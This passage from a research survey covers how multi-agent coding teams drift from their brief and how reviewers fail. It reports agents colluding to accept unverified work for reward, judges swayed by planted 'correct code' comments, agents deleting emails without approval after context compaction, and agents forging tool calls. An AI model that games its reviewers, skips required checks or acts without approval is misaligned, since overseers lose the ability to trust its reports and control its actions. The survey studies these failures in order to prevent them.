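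Of 4,190 explanations the models gave for rejecting correct programs, 48 per cent claimed a logic error, often without an example that anyone could check, and 14 per cent relied on a requirement that the model had made up. To catch these mistakes, Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the reviewer's corrected version on a set of tests, including extra ones based on the program's stated requirement. If the correction passes a test that the original fails, the reviewer has probably found a real fault; otherwise, there is no evidence for its complaint.

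### Faulty variants that the tests must catch

An adversarial agent can also attack the tests by writing mutants, which are copies of a program, each with a small deliberate fault. A tester then has to write tests that catch them. A mutant that passes every test shows a specific gap in the test suite.

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents the source code of a program that is assumed to be correct. The tester writes a first set of tests while the other agent writes mutants, which are copies of the program with one line changed. The system runs the tests on every mutant that compiles, and a mutant survives if it passes them all. For each surviving mutant, the tester sees the original line and the changed one, and writes a test that should fail on the mutant and pass on the original. The other agent then adds mutants on lines where earlier ones survived and on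 lines that no test has run. The tester always goes last so that it can respond to the final batch of mutants.

On 200 real bugs from Java projects, the resulting tests caught 66.6 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the best earlier tool based on a language model. A smaller trial, on 50 of these bugs with a weaker model, measured the effect of the feedback. Tests from the full procedure caught 54 per cent, while tests written in one round without feedback caught 26 per cent. When the tester learned that some mutants had survived but not which ones, its tests caught 40 per cent.

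A bug made a chart-drawing library crash when the left-hand block was wider than its container. Neither the tester's first tests nor those from the other tools included such a block. Two of the 70 mutants removed or reversed the calculation that prevents a negative width, and both survived. The tester inferred from them that it should try a block wider than the container.

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured what later rounds add to a first set of tests. He had a model write five starting suites for each of four Python modules, and froze each suite so that later rounds would start from the same tests. A rule-based tool generated the mutants. Another instance of the same model, acting as a critic, then wrote tests for the mutants that the starting suite missed. On average, the critic caught 78 per cent of these (95 per cent interval, 59 to 94 per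 cent). Otterson is the paper's only author and discloses that an AI assistant drafted it, but he published the plan for this experiment before running it.

Neither system depends on a model's opinion, because running a test shows whether it catches a mutant. Mutants also reveal worthless test suites. In one of Otterson's projects, the existing tests caught none of 255 mutants because no test imported the mutated module.

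Otterson also has some evidence on whether the critic should be a different model from the tester. When the tester was an Anthropic model, an OpenAI critic caught 18 percentage points more of the survivors than an Anthropic critic did. He calls this a pilot result, and a single starting suite accounts for much of the difference. His first experiment seemed to show an overwhelming advantage for the OpenAI critic, but a review found that an output limit had cut off the other model's longer replies.

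A mutant can also imitate gaming. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method that gives a model the problem, a correct solution and the visible tests, then has it write a variant that passes all the visible tests but fails at least one hidden test. The coder in version A of the date parser produced this kind of program, so a team could use such variants to find gaps in its visible tests before a coder exploits them.

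These methods all need a correct program to start from, and a team whose goal has drifted doesn't have one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a tool given a buggy program would treat the bug as expected behaviour. In version B, the parser reads ambiguous dates month first. A test that correctly expects an error would fail on this parser, and Otterson's procedure would discard it as a bad test. Tests written to catch mutants of the drifted parser would thoroughly check the wrong rule.

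### What sways a model judge

When a judge reads a program instead of running it, the coder controls much of what the judge sees. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took correct and incorrect solutions to 200 problems in each of five programming languages, changed them in ways that did not affect how the programs ran, and asked model judges whether each solution was correct.

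A comment that read "correct code" made judges more lenient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 80.7 per cent of the faulty Python programs without the comment and 65.3 per cent with it. Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 83.5 to 58.1 per cent. Comments that described the wrong task made judges stricter. GPT-4o accepted 86.5 per cent of correct Java programs without such comments and 59.8 per cent with them.

Padding also made faulty programs more likely to pass review. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 63.5 per cent of faulty Python programs in their original form, but about 47 per cent when each contained eight unused functions. Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings reduced the rate from 63.5 to 51.8 per cent, although a human reader would find such code harder to follow.

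Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict helped somewhat. In a trial with Gemini, the average effect of the six kinds of change on verdicts about faulty programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points. But Gemini's average accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

The text around the code can also affect a judge's verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard asked judges which of two programs was better, and added cues to the prompt such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one program was a refined version. Judges tended to move towards the program the cue favoured, so accuracy rose when that program was the better one and often fell sharply when it was not. An irrelevant distraction reduced one GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5 to 62.5 per cent when comparing tests. In a team, a mention in a handover note that a senior engineer has already approved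 the work could act as such a cue.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard recommend showing each pair in both orders and measuring how much such cues change the verdicts. It would also make sense for a team to remove comments from the code and keep the coder's messages away from the reviewer. The team also has to decide what happens when no verdict arrives, since one general-purpose Qwen model in the study answered in the required format only about 44 per cent of the time.

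A coder could exploit these biases to game the reviewer. If the reviewer's approval is the metric and the coder can revise its work until it passes, the coder may learn which comments get a program accepted. Neither study tested this, because the researchers added the cues themselves in both.

### Two agents that stop checking each other

A reviewer can also become less strict over time, even when nobody tries to deceive it. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, using a game in which two agents repeatedly check each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the game, analyse the records Shi and colleagues published, and train a model to keep following the game's rule.

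The game has ten episodes. In each one, both agents use tools to complete a task of their own, such as analysing code or extracting records. They then exchange five rounds of messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule requires each agent to base its verdict on the other's complete log of tool calls, with nothing changed or summarised. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and a message can have at most 200, so the complete log never arrives and the rule allows only rejection.

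After giving their verdicts, the agents learn whether each was right about the other's work. Both agents receive 10 points for every correct verdict, whichever of them gave it. Each agent then writes a private note about the episode and keeps it for later episodes. The instructions tell the agents to maximise their total reward while complying with the rule, and to use completed episodes to improve.

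Luo and colleagues report that, across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of complete runs of the game. Shi and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log. Collusion in this sense never happens in the first episode, and it doesn't require either agent to intend any deception.

More capable models did not collude less. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for evaluation, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14 per cent for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85 per cent for its Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the tasks, with 91.5 per cent correct, but colluded in 82 per cent of episodes.

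### Why accepting pays

The scoring explains why agents abandon the rule. Suppose a reviewer has no log, and the other agent's work is correct with probability p. Accepting is right with probability p, so it earns 10p points on average. Rejecting is right only when the work is wrong, so it earns 10(1 − p). Accepting therefore earns more whenever p is above one half.

In Luo and colleagues' study, the untrained Qwen3.6-27B model completed about 87 per cent of its tasks correctly. At that rate (p = 0.87), accepting earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. In 87 per cent of episodes, an agent that follows the rule also learns that its verdict was wrong.

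An obvious remedy is an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1, an incorrect one scores −1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. The average scores without the log are then:

- accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- reject: (1 − p) − p

The two are equal when λ = (4p − 2)/(1 − p), and rejecting scores higher only if the penalty is larger than this. At p = 0.87, the extra penalty must be more than about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. The threshold rises to 36 times at p = 0.95 and 196 times at p = 0.99, so a penalty that works for a team may fail when its agents improve. A very large penalty also makes training depend on a few rare cases of bad work.

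The agents' private notes show how they respond to this incentive. 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. By the fourth episode, one had written, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Among Qwen agents that were still rejecting, 63.8 per cent accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2 per cent and zero. The notes alone don't prove that the feedback caused the change, but they often mention the feedback, and the agents followed the rule at first.

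### A rule repeated in every episode

The game repeated the rule in every episode, so the agents did not forget it. But by the sixth episode, every untrained Qwen agent in Luo and colleagues' evaluation had accepted without the log. Repeating the rule was therefore not enough to keep the agents following it when feedback kept contradicting it. Repetition may still have delayed the change, but testing that would require a comparison with agents that saw the rule only once.

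Many agents mentioned the rule while breaking it. Of the untrained model's verdicts, 72.5 per cent mentioned the required log and 72.5 per cent accepted the work without it, so at least 45 per cent did both. One agent noted that it had not received the complete log but accepted the work anyway, because earlier rejections "without complete evidence" had been marked wrong. The rule was still in the agent's context but no longer determined its verdict, much like the security approval that became a formality in Sun and colleagues' example.

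The feedback produces this decay, though it looks like goal drift because it builds up gradually while the text of the rule stays the same. The untrained agents gave in after an average of two contradicted rejections. The chance that an agent would give in next rose from 30 per cent after the first contradiction to 83 per cent after the third. Since the score explains the behaviour, this is closer to gaming in the strict sense. Someone who saw only the later episodes might diagnose drift and restate the rule, even though the agents were already reading it in every episode.

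Shi and colleagues also tried limiting how much of the earlier interaction the agents could see. Luo and colleagues report that this reduced collusion, though they don't say by how much. The result fits the explanation, since an agent that cannot see past feedback has less reason to relax the rule. But the limit also takes away information the agent may need for a long task. Removing the reward later may not be enough to stop collusion. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Cahyono (2026) in which colluding agents kept accepting unverified work after the incentive was gone and they had a new partner.

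The design of the game is part of the problem. An agent without the log can only accept or reject the work, and the feedback treats a rejection as a claim that the work is wrong. With a third verdict for work it cannot verify, the agent could follow the rule without making that claim, and the people running the team would learn that the logs are not getting through.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

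Luo and colleagues left the game as it was and changed how they trained the model. Their method, PROVE, rewards a verdict according to whether the complete log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores higher than accepting, whatever the value of p, but when the agent has the log, a correct verdict scores higher than refusing to check. This matters because the training also included games in which the log could be sent, and an agent that rejected everything would be useless in those games.

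A simple program splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as having arrived if at least 99 per cent of them appear word for word in the messages. During training the agents still saw the game's original feedback, so they had to learn to follow the rule while being told they were wrong. The training also rewarded each private note based on the next verdict, and each agent's own task based on whether its answer was correct.

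Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and evaluated it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. When the log could not be sent, collusion fell from 65.0 per cent of episodes before training to 1.0 per cent after. The share of verdicts in which individual agents accepted without the log fell from 72.5 to 5.5 per cent. Across both versions of the game, task success was 87.0 per cent before training and 86.5 per cent after. The interval for this difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a small loss is possible.

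Training reduced the influence of the feedback. When told that a rejection was wrong, the untrained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 78 per cent of the time, and the trained agents 32 per cent. In the episode after such a note, the untrained agents accepted without the log 72 per cent of the time, and the trained agents 9 per cent. A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when its partner was untrained, accepting without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The partner went on accepting about as often as before.

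Rewarding the agents for their own tasks also helped. Luo and colleagues reported 86.7 per cent task success with that reward and 80.8 per cent in a shorter training run without it. The same model does the work and reviews it, so training it only to review can make its work worse.

When the log could not arrive, the trained agents followed the rule and rejected work, but about 86 per cent of the work they rejected was correct. In a real team, these false rejections would block most of the useful output until someone found a way to send the logs.

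When the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted the work 92.3 per cent of the time after receiving it, about the same as before training. But 33.0 per cent of their verdicts still accepted work without the complete log, down from 47.5 per cent. In some of these cases, the log had arrived with small formatting differences. Under a check that ignored such differences, the share of verdicts that broke the rule by accepting work without the log fell from 35.0 per cent before training to 21.0 per cent after.

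The trained model also followed the rule when Luo and colleagues reworded it or changed the length of the messages. However, they trained only one model, in one environment, and the rule is unusually easy to check. A program can check whether a log has arrived, but not whether a design fits what the users wanted. Approving code only after its tests pass would be a similar rule, provided the agents cannot alter the evidence. Luo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents forged tool calls in their own transcripts. They suggest signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

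## Restating the goal to agents that have drifted

A failed test can show agents that their work no longer fits the brief, but they may still not know what the brief required. Restating the goal can fix this. The people running the team can state the goal more forcefully in the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions at the start of its context. They can also send reminders at intervals, or have each agent write a short recap of the goal before every step.

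How well restating the goal works depends on why agents drift. An early instruction may lose influence as newer text accumulates after it, and a reminder would then help by moving the goal closer to the agent's next step. But language models also tend to continue patterns in their context. If an agent has pursued the wrong goal for twenty steps, its context contains twenty examples of doing so, and a single reminder may not outweigh them.

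### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues built a test in which an agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. Its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent receives a budget and a list of stocks and uses tools to buy and sell. The fast-growing stocks have high emissions and the low-emission stocks grow slowly, so the agent can't serve both goals at once.

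The agent then receives news articles and emails that push it towards the other goal. If its goal is to minimise emissions, it might read that its strategy is costing pensioners money. None of these messages instructs it to change its goal. Those that appealed to its helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in runs with and without pressure. If the share drops from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it, the drift score is 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs.

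They tried two system prompts. The plain one described the goal, and the stronger one added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should completely ignore the other goal. With the plain prompt, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. The stronger prompt significantly reduced drift for every model and both goals, nearly eliminating it.

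This probably overstates what repeating a goal can do, because the stronger prompt adds information as well as emphasis. An agent told only to maximise profits might reasonably think that a fund should listen to its investors, and the stronger prompt rules this out.

The stronger prompt also failed in a harder version of the test, where the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to reducing emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and the drift grew with the length of the profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, but after the longest profit phase, with pressure added, it failed to sell most of its old stocks. Arike and colleagues measured this failure separately, as the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus the same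 share in a run without the profit phase, and Claude scored 0.72. Across the models, failing to sell was a bigger problem than buying the wrong stocks.

### Distance or imitation

Arike and colleagues then altered the profit phase to find out what caused the drift. They first replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless token. The goal was just as far back in the context, but the drift scores were much lower than after a real profit phase, with one exception. Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift.

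Next, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these the context contained, the more the agents drifted, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected. This points to imitation, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

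In another variant, the researchers emptied the context at the end of the profit phase, leaving only the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. The agent had the same goal and the same unsuitable stocks as before, but no record of buying them. Removing the old examples, for instance by handing the task to a fresh agent without the history, may therefore reduce drift more than adding a reminder after them.

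A recap before each step might work better than an occasional reminder, because every recap becomes another example of an agent reasoning towards the right goal. Weak evidence supports this. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Claude began to make some wrong purchases when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Arike and colleagues suggest that Claude's written reasoning helps keep an agent on its goal, but most of these differences were not significant.

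### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* describes the same test with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The researchers ran the Claude and Gemini models both with and without extended reasoning before each answer. They also changed the drift score so that it describes the portfolio at one moment:

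GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (Sₜ − Mₜ) / Bₜ

Here Sₜ is the amount invested at step t in stocks that fit the goal, Mₜ is the amount in stocks that do not, and Bₜ is the total budget. With $80 million in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. The earlier score adds up purchases over a whole run, but this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio.

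With profit as the goal, the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the new model continue for 10 more steps. The system prompt still contained the right goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, continued to drift and usually made the portfolio worse. Claude and Gemini with reasoning mostly recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

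A second takeover test required a change of goal. GPT-4o mini reduced emissions for 32 steps, then ran for 10 more with profit as the goal, before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only newer model to bring its drift consistently to zero within 10 steps, though Gemini with reasoning also did so when the emissions phase lasted 16 steps. GPT-5.1 was therefore the only model that was resilient in every version of the stock-trading test.

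The pressure takeovers all started from one record of one GPT-4o mini run, and most models' results varied widely between repeats, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that several inherited drift. The task matters too. The researchers also had the models order an emergency-room queue by insurance status, while messages urged them to treat the sickest patients first. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After a takeover from a drifted run, only Qwen3-235B still showed noticeable drift. One reason may be that a queue is easier to correct than a portfolio, since the agent only has to sort it again.

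### When a clearer or newer instruction helps

The researchers also tested whether a clearer system prompt would help models that took over a drifted run. The prompt from the earlier study required the agent to use its whole quarterly budget for the goal, but didn't mention the stocks it already held. They added a sentence saying the budget included earlier investments, which the agent could sell if they were no longer the best choice.

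GPT-5-mini benefited most. It had struggled to follow the goal fully with the original prompt, but followed it consistently once the sentence was added. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. GPT-5-mini seems to have lacked the information that the goal applied to old holdings. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, a model may interpret an unclear goal to suit its existing preferences. The added sentence would help in that case too, because it leaves less room for interpretation.

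A goal-reversal test shows that agents can overlook a completely new goal. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, sent no message about the change, and let the same model continue for 10 more steps. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept buying for profit. In one of these runs, Claude ranked the stocks by growth and put the whole quarter's budget into the top two.

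With reasoning turned on, Claude usually noticed the new goal. In one run, it realised that its holdings were among the heaviest emitters and decided to sell them all. Reasoning before each step may have acted as a recap, letting the model compare its instructions with what it had been doing.

A restatement might also have more effect as a new message than as an edit to the system prompt. In a separate test, the researchers set profit as the goal in the system prompt, then immediately set emissions as the goal in a user message. Claude without reasoning and both versions of Gemini mostly obeyed the later message, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run. Both instructions came at the very start, so the test doesn't show how well a reminder would work after many steps of contrary behaviour. It does suggest that in a team of agents, a handover note that misstates the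 goal could override the brief.

### Knowing the goal without acting on it

Several models could name the right goal and still didn't pursue it. In the second takeover test, they put each new quarterly budget into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought, even though the system prompt explicitly covered earlier investments.

Qwen3-235B did the same in a run it had carried out alone from the start. Three steps after the change of goal, it wrote that profit was now its sole objective and identified two poorly performing stocks as "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders or signals from the system". It already knew the goal was profit, so another reminder would have given it no new information.

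Correcting only new purchases is also a slow way to repair a portfolio. Suppose an agent inherits $90 million of unsuitable stocks and receives $10 million to invest each quarter. If it puts all the new money into suitable stocks but sells nothing, after ten quarters it holds $100 million of suitable stocks and $90 million of unsuitable ones. Ignoring changes in price, its drift score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10/190), or about 0.47. Selling the old stocks in the first quarter would have reduced the score to zero.

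The same could happen with the date parser. After a reminder, the coder might make every new function reject ambiguous dates but not fix the old parser or the tests that the tester had rewritten to expect a date. The reminder should therefore include an instruction to compare existing work with the brief and correct whatever conflicts with it. For the fund manager, the instruction would be to list and sell every holding that no longer fits the goal. Nobody has compared such an instruction with a plain reminder in this test, so its advantage is only plausible.

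Older models more often seemed to have lost the goal. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run to state the goal they were following, the answers largely matched the agents' behaviour. GPT-4o mini stated a wrong or mixed goal in most of its runs that combined a change of goal with pressure. A reminder makes more sense for such an agent than for one that can already state its goal correctly. Asking agents to state their goal takes little effort, so a team could do it before deciding whether to send a reminder.

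*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also argues that goal drift includes at least two failures that need different repairs. When the agent lost only the store that recorded its commitments, it abandoned its own plan at almost every step. Another failure, which the paper calls binding drift, stopped appearing at each step once ordinary code took over that part of the model's work. The experiment separates the two failures, but it doesn't show that repairing either one improves the agent's work, because the agent completed none of its tasks in any setup.

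### Reminders during a conversation

The stock-trading experiments changed the system prompt but did not include reminders along the way. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested reminders in simulated conversations with an airline or a shop. One model plays a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, and another plays the service agent. The researchers studied drift in the customer and restated its goal at turns 4 and 7.

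They compared the customer model's predictions for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same conversation and the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ. Another model rated how well each reply fitted the customer's goal, character and situation on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages over all turns were:

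| Customer model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders reduced divergence by 6 to 12 per cent and raised the ratings by 16 to 27 per cent. For most models, divergence fell immediately after a reminder, but it sometimes rose again in later turns. GPT-4.1 is only a stand-in for ideal behaviour, and a customer that has just read its goal may mention it more often, which could raise its rating. Dongre and colleagues do not report whether the reminders helped customers achieve their goals.

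Even without reminders, divergence did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how divergence D changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g describes the systematic change in divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls high values down and low values up, divergence settles around a stable level, which regular reminders should lower. To estimate this level, the researchers fitted a straight line, a + bD, to the change in divergence between turns. The estimate is D = −a/b, where the change is zero on average.

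The results only partly support the model. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, although Dongre and colleagues describe the downward shift as consistent. The fitted slopes also raise doubt. For the larger LLaMA model without reminders, b is −1.05, so the next turn's divergence is a + (1 − 1.05)D, which gives the current divergence a weight of only −0.05. How far the LLaMA model strays in one turn therefore barely predicts how far it will stray in the next. This fits the finding that divergence doesn't build up, but it also means that there was little gradual drift for a reminder to reverse.

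Part of the study used a different task, in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user asked for a more conversational tone and a personal anecdote. The researchers count following these later requests as drift. In ordinary use, the user may have changed their mind, and a reminder of the original instructions would then make the result worse, so a team should check that those instructions still apply before restating them.

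### Reminders in a team

Almost all of this evidence comes from single agents. Even in the takeover tests, one model continues another's record with no other agents present to remind it of the goal or draw it away again.

Shen and colleagues ran the closest test in a team, adding a steering agent to a team of five agents that searched for answers to factual questions. The steering agent received the overall goal and the messages that the others passed on. At each handover, it could let a message through, attach guidance or send the work back. This goes further than restating the goal, because the steering agent judges what has gone wrong and can suggest what to do next.

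Without special training, the steering agent made the team worse. The team alone scored 42.5 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. When the steering agent intervened at about a quarter of the agents' turns, the score fell by 1.0 point. When it had to intervene at every handover, the score fell by 7.1 points, and the average number of turns per question rose from 9.2 to 24.1.

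Shen and colleagues then trained the steering agent by letting it try several interventions at the same point in a task and rewarding those that led to better answers than no intervention. The trained agent raised the team's score by 3.9 points at the lower frequency and by 5.3 points when it intervened at every handover. With intervention at every handover, the team needed 11.9 turns per question, only slightly more than without the steering agent.

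The gains came mainly from questions that require several facts, with the score on one set of these rising from 38.8 to 56.9. On two of the three sets of simpler questions, the team still did worse with the trained steering agent than without it. A team probably has less opportunity to drift on simpler questions, so an intervention is more likely to interrupt work that was going well.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting drift. In a related trial with a single search agent, the steering agent ran on a stronger model than the agent it supervised, so it may also have contributed better ideas about where to search. Shen and colleagues did not test a plain reminder, in which the steering agent sends only the original question at each handover. That test would have shown how much restating the goal helps a team without a second agent's advice.

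## Shared memory and oversight by an orchestrator

A reminder helps only if the agent that sends it still has the right goal. In a long project, that agent and the agents it writes to have usually summarised their own histories several times. A team therefore needs a copy of the brief that no summary can change, and an agent that checks the work against that copy.

### How the date rule disappears

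In version B of the date parser, the rule to reject ambiguous dates became advice to take care with them and later an instruction to read them month first. The first change could happen when an agent shortens a handover note and merges the rule with others about unusual inputs. The second could happen when a later agent summarises the team's progress, sees that the parser reads 03/04/2025 month first, and records this as the way the library handles such dates. The next agent then reads this description as an instruction.

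Suppose each summary keeps the rule's meaning with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The rule then survives 20 summaries with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If the agents reread the brief after every fifth summary, the rule has to survive only five at a time, and its chance of being in place is lowest just before a rereading, at 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. Averaged over the 20 summaries, the rule is in place 86 per cent of the time with rereading and 61 per cent without.

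Rereading limits how long the agents work without the rule, and so how much work they have to correct afterwards. It doesn't prevent losses, so the chance that the rule never drops out in 20 summaries is 0.36 with or without rereading.

The odds are worse for a brief with many constraints. If there are ten, and summaries lose them independently, the chance that all ten survive until the next rereading is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The team could reread the brief more often, but storing the constraints separately from the summaries would be simpler.

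### What summaries leave out

A survival rate of 0.95 is optimistic. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the software around it usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects side constraints, instructions that limit how an agent does a task but aren't its goal.

In one experiment, an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted none before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when a message told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary kept the constraint in only 25 sessions, and the agent violated it in 2 of those (8 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 75 (about 37 per cent).

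Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced violations from 30 to 13. Some may have remained because the summary could also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues then placed constraints in histories of chats, tool use and online research, each about 100,000 tokens long, and found that summaries kept 17 per cent of the constraints on average. Summaries of short histories kept far more, about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens in one setting. An instruction to preserve constraints also helped, but summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40 per cent.

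*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on long programming tasks. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program by observing its behaviour. Three rules prohibited copying the original program, using the internet and building on the original. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

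The first summary lost a larger share of the rules than later ones did. It kept about two-thirds of them, and about a third of the original rules remained after ten summaries, so each later summary kept about 93 per cent of the rules it received, on average. A rule that appears in one summary may look like something the next should include. The average may also combine models that lose most rules at once with models that keep them, since Salle and colleagues found large differences between models. Either way, the first summary is the one most worth checking against the brief.

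These losses had little visible effect on the scores, and for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task performance. An agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in its context once a summary omits it. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to avoid roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A team judged only by its tests could lose most of its constraints without any change in its results.

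### Keeping the brief out of the summaries

The most direct solution is for the software to insert a fixed copy of the brief into every agent's context. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this for instructions that users give during a session. A separate step collects the constraints from the history, stores them apart from the summary and adds them back after compaction. This kept over 90 per cent of constraints in all three settings, and models then chose the compliant action in 93.4 to 96.3 per cent of test questions.

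Storing the history where agents can look it up may not be enough. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. The agent scored no better than with an ordinary summary, and on a set of research tasks GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The comparison measured task performance rather than compliance with rules, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to search for it.

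Giving each new worker a fresh context removes the record of earlier mistakes, which the stock-trading experiments suggest agents tend to imitate. The worker receives the brief, its own assignment and the current files. But it loses the reasons for earlier decisions, so it may repeat an approach that another agent tried and abandoned. The files can also carry drift into the fresh context. A new coder on the date parser would find tests that expect 03/04/2025 to produce a date, and without the original brief it would probably trust them.

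When several agents write to the same memory, the team also needs rules about what they may write. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises research showing that when software merged stored notes, the merged note kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored note with how much authority it had eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

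Such labels would help with the date parser. Each note could have a label showing whether it came from the brief, a planner's decision or an agent's observation of the code, and the software could prevent agents from changing notes from the brief. "Ambiguous dates: month first" would then be labelled an observation, so the next agent could see that the users had not asked for it.

Memory also needs a way to retire old notes. According to the same survey, once earlier facts had reversed, agents whose memory only added entries did worse than agents with no memory, while revoking the contradicted entries preserved accuracy. Users likewise need a way to replace rules in the brief. If they decide to accept ambiguous dates after all, a fixed copy of the old rule will hold the team to a goal the users have abandoned.

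### Comparing memory with a reference record

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. Its framework, Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM), has a working memory that agents can update, a log of raw observations that they can add to but not edit, and a set of protected core facts. Software rejects any update to the working memory that contradicts the core facts. At regular intervals, the system also corrects the working memory by comparing it with the log.

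Lam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who says they like mildly spicy food. One summary changes this to "likes spicy food" and a later one to "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests ghost pepper wings, though the log would still contain the original statement.

They also give a theorem about how far memory can drift. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates can be as large as T × ε. Correcting the memory every N updates limits the error to about N × ε, plus whatever error the correction leaves behind. With ε = 0.01, the limit after 50 updates is 0.5 without correction and 0.05 with a correction every five updates, plus that leftover error. Rereading the brief every five summaries helps for the same reason.

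The theorem assumes that each correction brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth. If a language model makes the corrections, this is the assumption that most needs testing. Lam and colleagues made no measurements, but present the benefit as a hypothesis and suggest testing it over more than 100 turns. They also acknowledge that the checks would slow agents down, and that a strict system might reject legitimate changes, such as a user's new address.

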